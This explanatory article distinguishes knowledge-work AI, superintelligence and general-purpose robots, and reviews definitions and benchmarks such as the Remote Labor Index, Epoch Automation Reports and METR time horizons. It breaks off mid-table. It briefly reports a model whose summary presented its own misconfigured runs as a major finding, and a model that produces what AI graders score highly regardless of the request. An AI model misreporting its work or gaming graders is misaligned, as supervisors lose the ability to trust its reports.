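# Knowledge-work AI, superintelligence and general-purpose robots as separate AI milestones

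## Three achievements that share the name AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose label for artificial intelligence (AI) that can take on roughly as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Several of the largest AI companies name it as their goal, but neither they nor the scientists who study it agree on what it is. The term currently covers at least three achievements: doing any job that a person can do at a computer, out-thinking the best human organisations, and doing physical work in unfamiliar places.

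The answer to "when will AGI arrive?" therefore depends on which achievement the speaker means. On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), ended the press launch of the new model GPT-6 Astra by welcoming his audience to the era of AGI. On the same day ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a test on which Astra had just set a record, wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. Neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

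Brockman and ARC Prize may have meant different things by "AGI" rather than disagreed about the machine. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), an opinion column that recounts the episode, sorts the uses of the term into three categories: AI that carries out well-specified tasks under human supervision, AI that an employer could trust to work unsupervised, and AI that surpasses everyone. People who believe that AI has already reached human level usually have the first in mind, while those who deny it are thinking of the second or third. None of the categories includes manual work, although one well-known test of AGI consists almost entirely of it.

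### What four definitions include

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Much paid work is physical, so on a literal reading a machine that could not lay bricks or turn a patient in bed might fall short of "most". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues review nine definitions of AGI in the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object to the use of economic value as a measure, because some abilities, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price, and a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it.

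OpenAI has used other wordings too. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or autonomy. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, the technology news site The Information reported that a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defines AGI as systems that can reach $100 billion in profits. A very profitable product that nobody would call general could satisfy that clause.

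Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, which they measure against people who have the relevant skill, so they compare a system's written English only with that of literate, fluent adults. The other axis is generality, divided into narrow and general.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
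| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, the voice assistant |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Imagen, an image generator |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system is rated at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, and the highest level for general systems is artificial superintelligence (ASI). Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. They do require metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help. They consider "Competent AGI" the best match for many existing definitions and place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional". Two people who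 both use "AGI" for cognitive work alone can therefore mean anything from the performance of the median skilled adult to that of the best in a hundred.

The grid leaves open which tasks count and what share of them a system must manage. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably short of 100 per cent, since individual people are not good at everything either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality instead of a simple choice between narrow and general. Google DeepMind researchers have since returned to the measurement problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

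Passing the coffee test, by contrast, requires a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in an interview that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A participant in a 2009 workshop on AGI at the University of Tennessee turned the remark into a test, and Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives the rules. The robot starts at the door of an ordinary home whose owner has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. It must knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen, supplies and equipment, make coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

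The proposer's case for the test is based on cost. Programmers could hand-code most of the separate skills, but building a coffeemaker into the robot would be far cheaper, so the only economical way to pass is to build a machine that learns household chores in general. He guessed that a ten-year-old could manage the test in most homes after about a week of demonstrations and practice. The test doesn't require accountancy, law or programming.

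Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, later included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among five tests of AGI. The other four are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and converting mathematical proofs into symbolic form. A system needs to pass only three of the five, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), so it could qualify without being able to cook.

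Some writers define AGI so demandingly that it is almost the same as superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. No person can do that, and the essay likens such a system to a large collection of top experts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks and "ASI" for a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts. A system with broad expert-level ability is already beyond AGI by this definition, but may only just qualify as "full" AGI by the first.

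### How the meaning moved

Early descriptions of what is now called AGI included physical work. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Mark Gubrud, who first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, described systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind.

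Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI among computer scientists in the early 2000s, when many in the field felt that it had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. They described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply the automation of most tasks that humans perform for pay. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), the roadmap from the Tennessee workshop, adopted Nilsson's statement as a practical goal but described the final goal as the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities, which is a different measure from paid work.

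Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection to the physical world as robots kept struggling to handle objects. She said the term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The robots' difficulty is known as Moravec's paradox, after a 1988 observation that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and often vice versa. Some critics also see a commercial motive and accuse the companies of watering down the definition to fit the models they have. OpenAI gave AGI less weight in the principles it published in April 2026 than in its charter, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

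The meaning of "superintelligence" also began to shift in 2026. On 29 September President Trump ordered US federal agencies to use "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Infobae reports that the order applies the new term to what US law already called AI: machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition includes a program that recommends films. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk made the same switch on calls with investors, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*.

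### Three milestones in place of one word

Giving the achievements separate names removes much of this confusion. Knowledge-work AI is an AI that firms could hire for any remote job, such as tax adviser, translator or software engineer, and that would do the whole job as well as a competent professional, without a person on hand to step in. It would not be superintelligence, because a good firm of human specialists would still do better work, nor would it be a general-purpose robot, because it could not do physical work.

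A robot with the hands and common sense of a capable handyman could mend the sink, cook a meal and clear the gutters in a flat it had never entered, then stack shelves in an unfamiliar shop the next day. It would have physical general capability, even if it could not audit a company's accounts.

A superintelligence that fails the other two milestones is harder to imagine, but one example is a machine that only answers written questions. Given a request for a proof, a drug design or an economic plan, it returns something better than ten thousand coordinated specialists could produce. It has no body. It also cannot send emails, open files or remember anything from one question to the next, so it cannot hold down a job unaided. Its owners could probably add those abilities before long, perhaps on its advice, and a strict definition of superintelligence would exclude it until they did. Competent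 AI office workers without superintelligence are much easier to imagine than a superintelligence that cannot do office work.

| Milestone | What it is | What would show it had arrived | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-work AI | AI that can do, unaided and to a professional standard, virtually any job a person can do entirely through a computer | Employers can hand over whole remote jobs, in almost any occupation, with nobody checking or repairing the work | Reliability over long tasks; learning on the job; judgement where instructions run out |
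| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at virtually all intellectual tasks | In field after field it solves problems that have defeated large expert organisations | Computing power; diminishing returns to research; the pace of experiments |
| Physical general capability | The ability of machines to do the wide range of physical work people do, in places and with objects they have not met before | Machines do household, repair, factory and care work in unfamiliar places, with no human steering from a distance | Dexterity; data about physical action; the cost and durability of hardware |

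Other writers use different milestones, such as self-sufficient AI, which could keep running and multiplying if all humans vanished. Surveys of researchers also use different wordings.

### Ideas for comparing the milestones

Each milestone can be dated from feasibility, when somebody could build a system able to do the work, or from deployment, when such systems are doing it at scale. Morris and colleagues argue that a demonstration should be enough to call a system AGI, because requiring deployment adds hurdles unrelated to ability, such as law, ethics and public acceptance. OpenAI's profit clause depends on sales as well as ability, so a system could have the ability for some time before anyone could invoke the clause.

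How an AI is deployed is also a choice. The same paper describes six levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that acts alone. More capable AI makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A driving instructor, for example, may prefer an ordinary car even when fully self-driving cars are on sale. Products can also perform below their potential. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write the instructions that produced its best work. Robots add a further delay, because a company can copy software at once but has to manufacture every machine.

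Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by running it on huge quantities of examples or practice tasks and gradually adjusting the numbers to improve the results. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a system. Effective compute also counts gains from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then round the product down from 11.25. They warn that each factor is uncertain.

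An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs and checking the results, unlike a chatbot that returns a single answer. The distinction matters especially for knowledge-work AI because almost no job consists of answering one question at a time.

The last idea is that AI ability is uneven. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists but does nothing else, and general systems are also strong at some tasks and weak at others. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, AI discovered wholly new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry". Researchers call such a profile jagged. People's abilities are also uneven and differ greatly from person to person, so *Keep the Future Human* denies that there is a single "human level" for a machine to reach. Genewein and colleagues expect the first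 system with median human ability on most cognitive tasks to already be superhuman on many of them.

Because AI systems have uneven abilities, small words in a definition of AGI, such as "most", matter. A system can pass a test of "most tasks" and still be hopeless at the rest, but a job usually requires all of its parts. An AI bookkeeper that never makes an arithmetic mistake but fails to notice a missing invoice still needs a human bookkeeper beside it. Its average score may look superhuman for years before an employer can let it work unsupervised.

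People debate whether these milestones are distinct, or whether a system that reached one would already have most of what the others require. They also debate whether the step from one to another is assumed too quickly. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes superintelligence as by far the highest bar in its glossary of milestones, and adds that it may come a short time after the others, for example through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. For that to happen, several separate premises about research, computing power and returns to effort would have to hold. The step from a thinking machine to a robot that can work in a stranger's kitchen depends on a different set of premises.

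## AI that can do any job done at a computer

Knowledge-work AI is AI that can do virtually any computer-based job, unaided and to a professional standard. Some forecasters call such a system a "drop-in remote worker", because an employer could give it a login and a manager and treat it like a new employee who works from home.

"Unaided" means that nobody has to check and fix every piece of work before it is used. The AI can still have a manager, since human employees also receive instructions, ask questions and show drafts to somebody senior. "Professional standard" means work that an employer or client would pay for, which is usually well below the best in the field. "Virtually any" means that an AI that programs excellently but cannot plan an advertising campaign does not qualify. The AI must also be able to do the whole job. A translator's job, for example, includes asking the client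 what an ambiguous sentence means, keeping to last year's terminology and warning in good time that a deadline is impossible.

People easily mistake AI that does many desk tasks, or that makes desk workers faster, for AI that can do any desk job. An AI that writes a translator's first draft may do the largest task in the job, but the client still needs a translator. The gain in speed can also be smaller than it looks, because some of the work shifts to other people. In a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, 40% said that in the past month they had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

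Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Jones he expects that for a time, people working with AI will outperform either alone. He thinks using AI alone will eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess. If he is right, AI could raise the output of office workers for years before it could do their jobs without them.

### How much work is at stake

Workers could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home, according to the best-known estimate, by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020). They used surveys of the typical activities and conditions in each occupation, and excluded occupations whose workers, for example, spend much of their time outdoors or operating machinery. The remaining jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46 per cent of wages. Poorer countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

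Working from home is not quite the same as working entirely through a computer. Dingel and Neiman classify nearly all teaching jobs as possible to do from home, but few parents who saw remote teaching during the 2020 school closures would consider it a full substitute for the classroom.

*What work can robots do?* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts hours of work instead of jobs. It classes about 80 per cent of US working time as exposed to either robots or large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Robots account for 34 per cent, which leaves about 46 per cent exposed to LLMs alone. Exposure is a loose standard, since it includes tasks that robots can do only in limited settings. The count of hours also includes the paperwork of nurses and builders, whose jobs as a whole lie outside this milestone. In the United States, knowledge-work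 AI would cover a little over a third of jobs and nearly half of pay, and it could take on some of the desk work in other jobs.

### Hard cases for the definition

"Virtually any" allows for some jobs that AI can't do, and it is not obvious how much those jobs should matter. One forecasting question asks in what year AI systems will be able to replace 99 per cent of current fully remote jobs. This wording is precise, but it makes the date depend on the hardest few jobs. Suppose that AI could do 97 per cent of these jobs in 2030 but didn't reach 99 per cent until 2040. The answer would be 2040, although most of the effects that make the question interesting, such as those on office employment and the pace of technology, would have begun ten years earlier.

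Forecasters could instead predict the consequences directly, such as when AI will have made half of all people permanently unemployable or doubled the rate of technological progress. Those events matter more to somebody planning a career or a policy, but they are much harder to recognise, because people could argue for years about whether the unemployed were unemployable or just out of work. The question about remote jobs is a better milestone for describing what AI can do, as long as readers don't put much weight on the last percentage point.

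An AI that can't do the last 1 per cent of tasks within a job still needs a human to work with it. For example, someone has to check the work of an AI bookkeeper that occasionally overlooks an invoice. A small gap like this in every job could therefore delay the whole milestone, though it would hardly matter if it were confined to a few unusual occupations.

Some of the last jobs may stay with people for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. The law may require a named person to sign a set of accounts or decide a case, even though that person can often work remotely. Such jobs show the difference between feasibility and deployment, because an AI whose audit would pass every professional check can do the work even if no regulator accepts its signature. Jobs that depend on a personal relationship are harder to classify. If a client is paying to talk to a human being, no AI can provide that, however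 skilled it is, so it seems fairer to leave such jobs out of the count than to treat them as AI failures.

Some jobs take months to learn. A new employee in a purchasing department doesn't know which supplier delivers late or which form the finance director reads, and nobody has written these things down. A fair test would give the AI as much time as a new employee gets, with the same colleagues and the same chance to learn from mistakes. Most current models don't update their weights, the numbers set during training, while they work. They can keep notes and reread them, but the notes help only if they include the details that matter later.

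EBR-bench tests whether AI models improve with practice by having them repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports little evidence so far that models learn from experience. One board game is weak evidence about office work, where a firm can at least write a manual for the model. But in many occupations, a system that didn't improve after a year in the job would fall short of an ordinary employee.

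The definition includes architects, jewellery designers and animators because they can work entirely through a computer, even though their work needs an eye for space and shape. Someone who steers a warehouse robot from a desk in another city also works through a computer, but an AI that could take over that job in any building would already have much of what a general-purpose robot needs. It makes more sense to count teleoperation as physical work done at a distance, so that the knowledge-work milestone doesn't include part of the robot milestone.

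### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

The closest thing to a direct test of knowledge-work AI uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on such projects from many sectors, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The typical project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some far longer projects raised the average to 28.9 hours.

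The AI receives the client's brief and all the files the freelancer had. Three trained evaluators then independently compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good an answer to the brief. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the tasks acceptably. Evaluators judged 45.6 per cent of the failed work to be of poor quality, sometimes childlike, and 35.7 per cent to be incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. Another 17.6 per cent had corrupt, empty or wrong files, and 14.8 per cent had inconsistent parts, such as a house that changed shape between two views. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval.

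Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The first published score for Fable 5 was 16.1 per cent, based on only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had finished, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, it would still have scored 14.6 per cent.

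Part of this rise came from changes that made the test fairer to the models, rather than from better models. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By mid-2026, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the models had up to 24 hours and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI also acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision.

By November the reported score had more than doubled again. *The Looming Labor Cliff*, a blog post by an industry analyst (Hinchcliffe, 2026), gives 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic published these comparisons when it launched Fable 5.2, so they deserve more caution than a result from the test's own designers. Hinchcliffe also warns against reading 41.3 per cent as a share of jobs.

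That warning matters because the index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose success takes months to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. An AI that scored 100 per cent would be an outstanding freelancer for well-described projects, but it might still be unable to hold a job whose requirements change every week.

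The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge had matched the human average on earlier models, but it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 per cent of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8 per cent, while people passed them on 6.25 and 8.33 per cent. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it to notice this, and the AI judge was weak at using software in the same way as the AI workers. This matters for whether AI can do the work unaided, because an employer who relied on AI to check AI would have let such work through.

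### A research office tests AI on its own work

Epoch AI tested AI agents on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the first attempt, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks that people at Epoch AI, mostly Ho himself, had already done. The agents failed all three, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) turned his experiment into a regular series, the Epoch Automation Reports. The series covers work such as graphic design and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric listing the points on which Epoch would judge an employee, and a score of 100 per cent means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

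Hong and colleagues count a score of 65 per cent as a failed task, because every submission would have been returned for revision or rejected if a person had handed it in. The models may also be earning the easier points, so they aren't necessarily 65 per cent of the way to automation. For example, they proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. In its summary, it presented these failures as a major finding about the models under study, which would have misled a supervisor who read nothing else.

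Newer models came closer on general measures of ability, but none of the six tested in November met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

The test makes AI look slightly less capable of office work than it is, for two reasons. Epoch's work relies heavily on judgement about research, while most office jobs are more routine. The researchers also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try and Epoch had begun to automate that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, AI will keep failing it until it can do almost all of the work.

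### Single tasks and long software projects

OpenAI's GDPval, a test from 2025, produced much more favourable results. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes how professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations in nine sectors. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly all sectors, and the share of comparisons that OpenAI's own models won rose from about 10 to 35 per cent in a year. The models did worse in occupations that depend on building relationships, working out what a request leaves unsaid, or making judgements that the data don't settle.

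OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on this test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Because this is OpenAI's result on its own private test, it is only a rough sign of direction.

The research organisation METR measures length instead of quality. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how often a model succeeds. They then fit a curve through the results:

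P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

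METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The test has too few tasks of that length to show where the model's success rate falls to one half. The best-known measure of progress therefore gives only a lower bound for the strongest models of late 2026.

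An employer would still need to check two days of work done by an AI with a horizon of 16 hours. If k is 1, the formula gives a horizon of 4 hours at 80 per cent reliability and less than 2 hours at 90 per cent. At 99 per cent, which is closer to what a payroll department needs, the horizon is about ten minutes. The true value of k varies between models, but the required reliability always changes the horizon a great deal.

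### Why the results disagree

| Test | What the AI receives | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One desk task with its files | Experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | Close to parity (2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project with brief and files | A client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% (October 2025); 41.3% by the developer's account (November 2026) |
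| Epoch Automation Reports | A regular task of Epoch's staff | 100% of the points expected of an employee | 65% on average (October 2026); no model met the standard (November 2026) |
| METR time horizon | Mostly software tasks of known length | Success half the time | At least 16 hours (spring 2026) |

GDPval's near-parity result and the Remote Labor Index's 2.5 per cent result appeared within about a month of each other, and both compare AI's work with that of professionals. Much of the difference comes from the amount of work each task involves. A GDPval task usually ends in a document, and its instructions include everything needed to produce it. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index can require a dozen files in several formats, all consistent with each other. Yet even the freelance projects come with a written brief. Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that progress on tests of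 this kind will correlate with economic usefulness, but that their tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

Scores drop sharply when the AI has to assemble the context itself. The benchmark AA-Briefcase consists of projects that would take weeks, with the relevant facts scattered over thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting every criterion on 3 per cent of the tasks. Weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that could be found only by combining several sources. An employer is less likely to notice these missing details.

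The 3 per cent figure also shows how much results depend on whether a test gives partial credit. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each one, it will score 90 per cent on average but meet all ten only 35 per cent of the time. A model can therefore earn 65 per cent of Epoch's points without finishing any task.

The AI's ability to check its own answer may matter even more than context. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) covers programming work that a computer can test easily. The AI writes a set of tests, changes the program until it passes them, and can repeat this for days. A bad decision seldom does lasting damage, because the next round of tests exposes it. On two such projects, each of which would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work, an AI system completed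 what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth after an hour or two of human guidance, though the code was of low quality.

Redwood Research estimates from such trials that in March 2026 the 50 per cent horizon was between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas. That is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's. A single model can therefore have a horizon of months, hours or less, depending on the task.

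Outside software, the idea of a time horizon may not apply. The Center for AI Safety looked for one in the freelance projects and found that the models' success rate did not fall as the projects took humans longer. The models could not do some jobs that professionals finish quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording or playtesting a game in real time, but they took minutes to complete some digital art and code that would have taken a person hours. Reading METR's figure as "AI can now do two-day jobs" extends a pattern from programming to occupations where it doesn't hold.

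Much of the remaining gap is in reliability. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test on spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. If all the questions were equally hard, that would correspond to about 91 per cent on a single attempt. A manager using an assistant with that score would get a wrong answer to roughly one question in eleven, with nothing to mark which answers were wrong.

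### How near the milestone is

People who think that knowledge-work AI is close can point first to how fast AI is improving. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 per cent to a reported 41.3 per cent in little more than a year, on the same pool of projects. Most people who saw the first result would have thought that automating whole projects was far off.

They can also point to work that benchmarks don't capture well. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the new model helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that it designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Those are a company's claims about its own product, but outside users have been impressed too. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking the model to start a business that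 would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water systems towns plan to build. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI. His definition of AGI is narrower than knowledge-work AI. It covers most intellectual tasks done at a computer and deliberately excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. He also finds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. His business plan is an example. An impressive first issue shows that the AI can start the job, but there would have to be paying customers a year later to show that it can do the whole job.

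There is also reason to expect the final stretch to look sudden. Hong and colleagues point out that people keep doing a task until AI does it well enough to take over. If AI now reaches 80 or 90 per cent of the required quality on many tasks, a modest improvement could make it good enough to take over a large number of them at about the same time. Employment figures would show little sign of this beforehand.

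Sceptics accept most of these facts but point out that progress has been fastest on tasks with complete instructions and results that a computer can check. Developers can train a model on millions of such tasks, and the model can correct itself while it works. Much office work meets neither condition. For example, nobody can run an automatic test of whether a redundancy letter is tactful, or whether a client who calls a proposal "interesting" wants to buy it.

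Experience with GPT-6.2 Astra supports this view. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not that matches the request. This is one commentator's impression, although he reports that most of the feedback was negative. If he is right, the newest models can score higher on tests without needing less supervision on a job.

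Extrapolating from the Remote Labor Index is risky because its scores are percentages, which cannot keep doubling. A score of 41.3% could double only once more. Progress after that would depend on the remaining projects, which every model has failed so far and which may be harder in ways the easier ones did not reveal. The test also leaves out client contact and long-running work, so completing every project would still leave obstacles to automating remote jobs.

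The two camps differ most on whether judgement is a separate bottleneck or a skill that will improve along with the others. Redwood Research has shortened its forecasts because of the software results, but it finds that AI has quite bad judgement in many domains and that this is improving substantially more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. It thinks this is because good judgement in one field doesn't transfer well to another. Where developers cannot train directly on a field, the gains come mainly from pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of general data, which advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. On this account, an AI could do years of programming unaided and still be unable to do an office manager's job. However, Redwood Research expected unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026 and thought that it might quickly remove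 these obstacles.

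## Superintelligence: how far above human counts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of the same name. He defines it as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". This excludes systems that are only slightly better than people, as well as systems that are far better in only one domain, such as chess computers. The definition doesn't specify which humans the system must exceed, and a machine could be far better at designing aircraft than any one engineer but worse at it than a company like Airbus.

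### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could be superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. If a lawyer's mind ran a thousand times faster, it would get through a year of thinking in less than nine hours.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. According to Leo and Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum encyclopaedia entry *Collective superintelligence*, the group must vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. An example would be a firm of ten million AI engineers that could design a new car, its factory and every supplier's parts at the same time.

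A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person but thinks much better, so it can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between people and other animals. A chimpanzee would not discover calculus even in a thousand years, and a quality superintelligence might similarly make discoveries that people never could.

The three forms are good at different tasks, but each could eventually build the others. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, adds that a fast mind can usually do anything a comparable group can, while a group has to split up the task and spend time communicating. Someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups bring together different knowledge and approaches,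 although a single fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

### A test against whole research fields

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare superintelligence with organisations instead of individuals. Their informal standard requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. The system must also be about ten times faster, finishing in a year or less. A group of that size is comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation.

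The 2010 limit prevents a circular result. People become more capable as their tools improve, so without the limit the experts could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

Nobody can run this comparison, because it would require assigning 20,000 physicists to one problem for a decade. In practice, the best evidence would be an AI solving problems that whole fields had tried and failed to solve.

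Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They rejected it because it could set a much higher bar than outperforming every organisation, since people might still improve a very powerful AI's work long after the AI alone had passed that point. They also found the name misleading, because people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

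### Four hard cases

| System | Bostrom's definition | Google DeepMind's test |
|---|---|---|
| A million copies of a competent office worker | Passes only if the group vastly outperforms existing organisations in many broad fields | Fails where the work needs expert insight |
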